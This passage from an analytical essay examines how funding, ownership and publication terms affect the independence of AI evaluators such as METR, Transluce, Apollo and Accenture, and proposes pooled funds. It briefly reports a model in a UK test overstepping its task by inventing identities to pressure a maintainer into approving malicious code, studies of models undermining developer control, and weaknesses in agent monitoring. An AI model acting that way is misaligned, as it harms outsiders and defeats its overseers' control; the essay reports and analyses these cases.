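Transluce also refuses money that gives a funder editorial control, and it owns no shares in developers. Nobody may evaluate a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. If a developer pays for an evaluation in future, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too.

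METR's policy is stricter because refusing a donation removes the incentive instead of only warning readers about it. Readers who learn about the 38% still have to guess whether, and how much, it affected a report. However, refusing money is easier for an organisation that can find it elsewhere, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71m in six months. A young evaluator with few other donors might have to choose between accepting employees' money and doing much less work.

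Both policies are based on donors' employment. The rule on METR's website covers employees of frontier AI companies, and Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave. Someone who left a developer last year and still owns millions of dollars of its shares has much the same financial interest as a current employee, but their donation wouldn't count towards Transluce's 38%, and METR's published rule doesn't mention such donations. A rule about shareholdings would address the conflict of interest more directly but be harder to apply, because an evaluator can find out where a donor works more easily than what they own.

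METR doesn't take money from developers, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a resource if nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period. Philanthropic grants usually meet this test, but credits from a provider meet it only partly. METR could use some of its $71m to buy tokens for public models at the normal price, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

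Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests, developed a difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, for OpenAI. It didn't disclose OpenAI's funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking result on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known who was paying, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Without disclosure, readers couldn't take the relationship into account, though none of this shows that the result was wrong. Epoch later said it should have been more transparent, and it now publishes a list of its engagements, including the one with OpenAI. Its other customers now include the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind and METR, another evaluator, so some evaluators also depend on other evaluators for income.

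### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will lead the work. This includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

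Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither option exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out this weakness in its own arrangement. But it also chose the evaluator, and it could have let someone else choose without a pooled fund. The contract is typical in this respect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers currently both choose and pay for their evaluations.

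The fee may not be Accenture's main conflict of interest, because the evaluator was already Anthropic's customer and sales partner. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other businesses adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Accenture's use of the programming tool Claude Code "our largest ever deployment".

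If Accenture earned $1bn a year from helping clients use Claude, and a report of a serious flaw made clients cancel 5% of this work, an honest report would cost Accenture $50m, even if Anthropic never complained. (The $1bn and 5% are invented.) Neither a pooled fund nor random assignment would remove this loss, because it comes from Accenture's own clients. The only remedies are to choose an evaluator that doesn't sell the developer's products, or to make Accenture give up either its evaluation business or its Claude business. Baghai and Becker's findings about Indian rating agencies that sold other services to issuers are a reason to worry about this conflict.

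Accenture also has reasons to be honest. It earns about $70bn a year from thousands of clients, many of whom would be furious to learn that it had hidden a flaw in software it told them to install. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes as similar to the one with Anthropic and announced a few days earlier. If clients lost confidence in Claude, Accenture could sell them help with OpenAI's models instead, which would reduce the revenue it lost by reporting a flaw honestly.

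Even if Anthropic's whole $1bn went to Accenture in fees, it would come to $200m a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, such a large company should have little trouble criticising such a small client, but that reasoning failed for Arthur Andersen, whose Houston partners depended on Enron even though the firm as a whole didn't. Faculty's managers are the people to worry about, because Faculty is a small part of Accenture and a contract this size could decide whether it grows or shrinks. Their incentives will depend on how Accenture pays and promotes them, and on whether the colleagues who sell Claude have any say over what they write.

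### When a developer wants to buy the evaluator

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired.

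The refusal is encouraging, but the episode shows how much a developer can offer an evaluator's owners. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25bn in February 2026, so a sale for $5bn would have brought its owners an extra $3.75bn. If an evaluator's owners hoped for a similar offer, and a harsh report made it one percentage point less likely, the report would cost them an expected $37.5m. That is about nine times the $4m at stake in the earlier example of a $10m client. The owners would have this incentive even if nobody at the developer mentioned a purchase.

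Goodfire's owners may have said no because they value its independence, or because they expect it to be worth far more than $5bn and, like ordinary investors, are waiting for a better price. They may have had both reasons. Anthropic joined a Goodfire investment round in 2025, so it owns part of a company that now works inside its main competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI might reasonably worry about its secrets, and readers might wonder whether Goodfire has a reason to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic.

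Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's current work looks a lot like a contractor's. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix problems in training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. A contractor that helps repair a model has less need to be independent than an evaluator whose report the public relies on, but it is a problem if readers mistake the contractor's work for that kind of evaluation.

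Scale AI mainly prepares training data for AI developers, but it also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank their models. In June 2025, Meta, itself an AI developer, paid over $14bn for 49% of the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but stayed on Scale's board. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave.

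Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta isn't an owner in the full sense, but its stake could still bias Scale's rankings. Moody's gave better ratings to companies in which its large shareholders had invested, and Meta, a large shareholder in Scale, is itself one of the companies Scale ranks. Nobody has shown that Scale favoured Meta's models after the deal. Scale's customers seem to have left mainly because they feared that Meta would learn what data they were buying.

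Their departure shows that an evaluator selling a stake to one developer may lose the business of every other developer. In principle this risk should discourage such sales, but Scale's existing shareholders received most of Meta's money, so they had less reason to care what happened to the business afterwards. The same is true of any owner who plans to sell, though here the buyer is also one of the companies the evaluator ranks.

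A developer can't buy a nonprofit and pay the proceeds to the people who run it, but it can hire them and their researchers at higher salaries. An evaluator that loses its ten best researchers to a developer may be worse off than one that has sold some shares.

### Shared donors and staff

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many nonprofit evaluators are too close to developers to count as independent. It examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that has called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that all but a few of them grew out of the same network of effective altruist donors. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

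One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. A second is the head of Guidelight, another member organisation, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund is one of METR's donors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" had the same kinds of connections to them. He also applies to METR the test in its own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less, and he suggests that many would.

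*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar complaint about Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it says directs about a third of AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The article's claim that AI safety has no safeguards against such conflicts is too strong, since both METR and Transluce have published conflict-of-interest policies. Coefficient Giving is not on METR's list of supporters, although the list is incomplete.

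Some of the donors have invested in developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another of METR's donors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient Giving's main donors. The announcement does not show who still holds shares or how many.

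Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these donors have since moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes part of the conflict, because donors can no longer get rich from shares they have given away. But a charity that holds shares in a developer and also funds an evaluator has more to give when the developer does well. The evaluator then has a small interest in the developer's success, even if everyone involved is selfless. The charity could avoid this by selling the shares and buying a broad index fund.

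The evaluators can make a stronger reply about staff. Few people know how to test the most advanced AI models, and many of them learned by working for a developer. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic might be more independent but find fewer problems. Recusal rules like Transluce's are meant to keep that expertise while excluding people with the clearest conflicts from the affected work. They work less well against loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of a job, because neither is a financial interest that someone would think to report.

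Bak-Coleman presents evidence of connections but not of biased reports. The connections could bias a report in either direction, since the same donor may own shares in Anthropic and fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. His comparison with oil companies suggests that evaluators will be too lenient, while his dismissal of "crank claims" about AI destroying humanity suggests that he also worries about exaggeration. To tell which effect is larger, if either exists, someone would have to compare these evaluators' findings with those of an equally skilled evaluator outside the network.

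So few evaluators operate outside this shared funding that the comparison is hard to make, and that may be the most serious drawback of shared funding. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of softening a particular finding. If their reasons are unrelated, both will soften it only 4% of the time, so a second opinion is a good check on the first. If the reason is a donor they share, both may soften it 20% of the time, and readers learn almost nothing from their agreement. This can happen even when the evaluators have separate boards, separate offices and impeccable conflict-of-interest policies.

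## What AI evaluators have published, and on what terms

It is easier to judge a published report if you know what the developer could have removed from it. METR is a useful case because it was a nonprofit throughout, while the terms on which it published kept changing:

| METR's evaluation | What the developer could do | What METR left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI could review and approve the text | Details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report |
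| AI agents inside four developers, February to March 2026 | Each developer could approve which confidential evidence appeared, but had no editorial control | Nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI could approve the text and block conclusions based on confidential information | Nothing that changed METR's conclusions or tone |
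| Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| The speed of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact confidential information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Lucas Sato listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online comment and said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the exercise with four developers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also wrote a private report for each company.

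Anthropic had the strongest legal right over METR's October review, which it could have blocked altogether, but it removed nothing. The heaviest redactions were in the November review, over which it had a narrower right. This is probably because METR had seen more for the November review, which relied on eleven weeks inside the company, while the October review relied on a single document. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that a developer has good reason to keep secret, so its report may leave out more of its best evidence.

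Contracts can also be stricter than the way people apply them. In June, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check only for confidential information, although OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions about risk. METR disclosed this right and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such an understanding is most likely to fail when a finding could delay a launch.

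### A critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

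Anthropic asked for no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback, and say that none of them affected their conclusions.

This is good evidence that a nonprofit can publish serious criticism under a veto, but much weaker evidence that vetoes are harmless, because readers never see the reports a developer blocks. If a developer commissioned 20 reviews and vetoed the four harshest, readers would see only the other 16, and the evaluators could truthfully write in each that the developer had changed nothing.

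Anthropic also had a reason not to use its veto here. METR had already published three reviews of the company's risk reports, so a missing fourth would have prompted questions. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and the others followed in March and May 2026. A developer that hires an evaluator once, without announcing it, can use a veto with much less risk of such questions.

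The May review was also critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey, and that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

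Anthropic planned to revise its Risk Report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, with an appendix on how they differed. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case. Outsiders can rarely compare two versions of an evaluator's judgement.

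In both May and October, METR criticised the developer's argument and agreed with its conclusion. METR gave reasons each time, and they may well be right. But an evaluator that wanted to stay on good terms with a developer might write the same kind of review, because the developer can tolerate criticism of its methods as long as the review concludes that the risk is low. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which an evaluator thought the risk was high.

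### The redacted assessment of Anthropic's research

Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the same calculation with every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

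Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can follow the benchmark calculation, but not much of the rest. METR confirms that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's contract allowed it to disclose the redaction, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

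Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, since evidence about how AI speeds up research also shows how to do it. But it means developers can often most easily justify removing the evidence that is most worth checking, and an outsider can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

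Press coverage can drop a conclusion's qualifications even when the conclusion was not redacted. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a simpler and firmer claim than METR's estimate about well-specified tasks.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's private and public risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), written by a consultant, reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was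 accurate but left out the uncertainty. Anthropic wrote this milder version, and METR could point out the difference because it had read both.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

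Being a nonprofit didn't protect METR from every pressure. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to developers. METR disclosed all of this, which counts in its favour, though an evaluator that kept quiet about such things would look more independent.

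METR has also criticised OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, and METR says it has not verified this.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

The embedded pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026 comes closer to a comparison between ownership forms, because one developer made agreements with four evaluators at the same time. Apollo Research, which is apparently a public benefit corporation, and Transluce, a nonprofit, have both described their terms:

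| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe limits | Can explain its working conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
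| Main extra restriction | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The evaluators' terms on redaction and on describing limits are much the same, despite their different ownership. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions an essential part of the pilot. METR had the same right at Anthropic, and Transluce will record its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators seem to have pressed for the right to explain their conditions whatever their legal form.

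The extra restrictions correspond more closely to each evaluator's work than to its ownership. Apollo is investigating whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing and internal use, so it needs to talk to the people who were there. Transluce is mainly reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public will hear only about released ones. This could matter a great deal if the internal model behaves worse.

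According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

Goodfire, the venture-backed evaluator in the group, is doing the work closest to a contractor's. Investors who want revenue may prefer a job that helps the client. But skill in interpretability is especially useful for debugging, so a nonprofit with the same skill might have received the same job. Since only one evaluator does this work, the effect of its ownership can't be separated from the effect of its task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols on matters such as employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. These shared protocols suggest that OpenAI shaped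 the terms more than the evaluators' owners did.

The rules on employees may be the most restrictive. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk to Apollo. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. For example, if an engineer outside the approved group knew that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, they couldn't tell Apollo in confidence. If an approved colleague mentioned it, Apollo could treat it only as a lead, and would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

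Requiring confirmation is defensible, because an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. The pre-approval is harder to defend, because the people a company leaves off the list may be those with the most to say.

Many researchers objected that the pilot falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which a six-week visit can't provide.

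OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since the evaluators will see things outsiders have never seen but much less than an employee would.

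Transluce's agreement could help with measuring softening, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This will let people other than OpenAI's managers compare the findings with the public report. But the committee is part of the organisation under evaluation, and it has no obvious duty to tell the public what it notices.

### FrontierMath and the leaderboard

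Publication terms can also stop an evaluator from disclosing who paid. Epoch AI said it was late to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath because its contract barred it from doing so until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. It regretted not negotiating harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had assured Epoch only verbally that it wouldn't train models on the problems, although Epoch held back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

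When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch tested the released version in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%. The released model was different, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI inflated its result. Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and still published a much lower score. It did not adequately disclose the relationship, but there is no sign that it softened the score.

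The most prominent dispute about a venture-backed evaluator concerns LMArena, now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that its rankings favoured a few large developers, partly because of private testing like Meta's before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights had shared about 30%. A developer can use such data to train a model to win votes. They also submitted two identical copies of one model and got different scores, which shows that a developer could gain just by submitting a model again.

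LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that every developer was free to submit more models. It argued that a company was not treated unfairly if another chose to run more tests. It disputed the paper's figures on open models and its simulations, and saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models appear in the rankings, so the critics had an interest in the outcome too.

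LMArena's reply doesn't address the main statistical problem, which is that the best of many scores is inflated even if every developer is free to test many variants. Readers needed to know how many variants each developer had tested, and LMArena could have published that number without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

LMArena publicly criticised Meta over Llama 4. The version that ranked near the top of LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned to please human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also released over 2,000 of the model's match-ups for public inspection and changed its own policy. It did this when its founders were about to need the goodwill of developers like Meta. But LMArena was only just becoming a company, so the episode is weak evidence of how investors affect an evaluator.

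### What government institutes publish

The UK's AI Security Institute has published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny, the model invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

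The institute reported this in August 2026 and published a further investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's own. Its parent department has an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services, so these publications are evidence against the worry that such agreements keep an institute quiet. The evidence is weak, because outsiders had already been affected and might have spoken up. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

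The institute has been less open about ordinary results. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Because it identified the models only by colour, a business choosing between two of them couldn't use the result, and no developer had to account for its model's performance.

Developers decide much of what the public learns about pre-release tests of their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American government institutes as well as private evaluators, and reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI judges what is relevant, so government ownership of an evaluator doesn't determine whether the public sees its findings.

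The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. In July 2025, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Two months later, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that they performed worse than leading American models and were far easier to misuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

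Eric Hartford, who builds open AI models, called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He mainly objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of openly available models as a national security threat without finding a back door or any sign that the models sent data to China.

CAISI's measurements could all be correct and still serve the policy of its owner, the government, which chose what to evaluate and announced the results. CAISI published no comparable report scoring an American product against its competitors. When it found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI described them in its own post and said it had fixed them within one business day.

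The difference in treatment could also come from the terms of access. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and DeepSeek had no right to review the report. American developers give CAISI early access under agreements that protect their secrets. Even an institute with no political motive might therefore publish more about the models it can download. One test would be whether CAISI is equally critical of American models with downloadable weights. Its DeepSeek study included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but mainly as a standard for judging the Chinese models.

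### What a proper comparison would need

These cases can't show whether ownership affects honesty, because there are only a handful and developers picked most of the evaluators, perhaps partly because they expected acceptable results. Nonprofits produced the most critical reports about American developers, but METR produced many of those, so the pattern may reflect METR more than nonprofits in general. Outsiders also rarely see what a report looked like before any softening, unless the evaluator publishes two versions.

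A fair test would give evaluators with different owners copies of the same model, the same access and time, and the same publication terms. Researchers would assign the evaluators at random. They would also need to know what faults to expect, so they could train some of the models in advance to have faults such as a tendency to hide mistakes. Missing a planted fault would indicate less skill, while recording it in the test logs but playing it down in the report would indicate less honesty.

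Each evaluator would also give a sealed draft to a third party before the developer saw it. Comparing the draft with the published report would show what changed during the developer's review. It wouldn't show what the evaluator had already left out for fear that the developer would object, so the logs and the planted faults are also needed.

The hardest requirement to meet is a large enough sample. Suppose that evaluators with one form of ownership soften 20% of their reports and those with another soften 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this twofold difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 reports from each group. The total of about 400 is more than twice the 166 or so outside evaluations that the study of 75 system cards found. Researchers would need fewer reports if both groups tested the same models, or if they counted individual findings,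 though findings in one report aren't independent of each other. Even so, a study of major releases alone would take years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by having evaluators test small models with planted faults, if the evaluators would treat a practice client as they treat one that might hire them again.

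## Rules for choosing, paying and checking evaluators

American lawmakers are already writing rules for AI evaluators, but it could take years to learn whether ownership affects how honestly evaluators report. Lawmakers can act before then, because the reforms with the best evidence from other industries changed who chose the inspectors and how often someone checked their work. Venture-backed firms, nonprofits and cooperatives could all work under such rules.

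### A pooled fund, step by step

A pooled fund collects money from many developers and pays evaluators that the developers didn't choose. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues set out a detailed plan for one in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private evaluators that a government licenses or designates. The plan has five steps:

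1. A law makes companies pay in advance. Fees follow a sliding scale that reflects how much work each company's models will probably need.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what. An evaluator that can test AI tutors doesn't automatically qualify to test hacking ability.
3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees and invites bids. Each bidder submits a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence it will need.
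4. A committee rejects bidders that lack the skills or security for the job, and only then compares prices. If several are left, they take turns or compete. The developer can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but can't pick the replacement.
5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. It checks that certified people did the work and followed the plan, but it doesn't see the findings.

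Under staged payments, an evaluator earns no more for a favourable report or for finding extra faults, so it has little financial reason to soften or exaggerate. But it also earns no more for an accurate report than for a careless one. Kalkar and colleagues deal with this by giving more work to evaluators that do well in inspections. A similar rule improved audit quality in Hurley and colleagues' laboratory experiment.

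The best evidence for a fund comes from the Gujarat trial. That trial combined central payment with assigned auditors and back-checks, so a fund lacking any of the three might not produce the same result.

The main drawback of Kalkar and colleagues' plan is the number of new institutions it needs. They acknowledge that most of these bodies don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluation. A regulator could get much of the benefit with fewer new institutions by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already do this when it wants an outside expert to review a financial firm. The Italian reform that Vannutelli studied also worked mainly by changing who chose the auditor. A developer that pays but can't choose has little leverage over the evaluator, although it could still dispute invoices or pay late.

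### A fund that developers can leave

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. Developers could start this fund without waiting for a law, but they could also stop paying.

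Suppose that five developers each give $20m a year to a voluntary fund, and that a harsh report about one of them adds a 40% chance that it will leave. The fund then loses an expected $8m a year. An evaluator that receives a tenth of the fund's money would bear $800,000 of this if the fund cut everyone's budget equally. If it earned the same $10m directly from the developer, its expected loss would be $4m. So even a voluntary fund would remove most of the evaluator's temptation to soften its report. But the fund's managers, who choose the evaluators, would now have $8m at stake and might quietly stop giving work to the strictest one.

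Developers could reduce this pressure by committing money for several years. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130m over six years into a trust and can't take it back. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, so the pressure returns as the money runs out.

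### Who would control a compulsory fund

Developers can't leave a compulsory fund, but they can try to influence the people who run it. Kalkar and colleagues would keep developers and evaluators out of its governance. A public body would approve its budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, the American audit inspector. Developers could still lobby that body to reduce the fund's budget. A government could also appoint people who would be lenient with a company it favours or harsh with one it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a standalone organisation may resist political pressure better than an agency, and note that the nonprofit ABET has long accredited American engineering degrees.

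A single fund would also leave evaluators with only one customer. At present, an evaluator that loses OpenAI's business can still work for Google DeepMind. Under a single fund, an evaluator that annoyed the fund's managers would have no other source of work. Every evaluator would then have a reason to slant its reports toward what the managers wanted, and a second opinion would be worth little, as it is when two evaluators share a donor. Foundations therefore have a good reason to keep funding some evaluators separately even if a compulsory fund exists.

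### Would assignment waste scarce expertise?

Few people can test the most advanced models well, so a random draw might send a generalist to do a specialist's job. The table applies DeAngelo's two-part measure of audit quality to three ways of choosing an evaluator. (The numbers are invented.)

| Evaluator | Finds the problem | Reports it if found | Readers learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, chosen by the developer | 80% | 60% | 48% |
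| Generalist, drawn from all evaluators | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Specialist, drawn from a qualified shortlist | 80% | 90% | 72% |

With these numbers, drawing an evaluator from the full pool is slightly worse than letting the developer choose, but drawing one from a shortlist is much better. Kalkar and colleagues' plan uses a shortlist for each kind of work.

The shortlist may be very short. If only three teams can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one has a conflict of interest while another is busy, a draw has only one possible result. The fund could still stop the developer from hiring a worse evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would also spend part of the money on training and on helping new evaluators get started, though this would take years to have an effect.

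Rotation wastes expertise too, because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work. One solution is a single, non-renewable term of, say, four years. The evaluator would have time to use what it learned, and no reason to please the developer in the hope of a second term. Vannutelli's results support this, since the Italian reform had more effect where the outgoing auditor could have hoped for reappointment.

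*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends the milder approach of accrediting evaluators and having someone broker their relationships with developers. This would protect expertise, but developers could still look for a lenient evaluator if they could turn down the broker's suggestions.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

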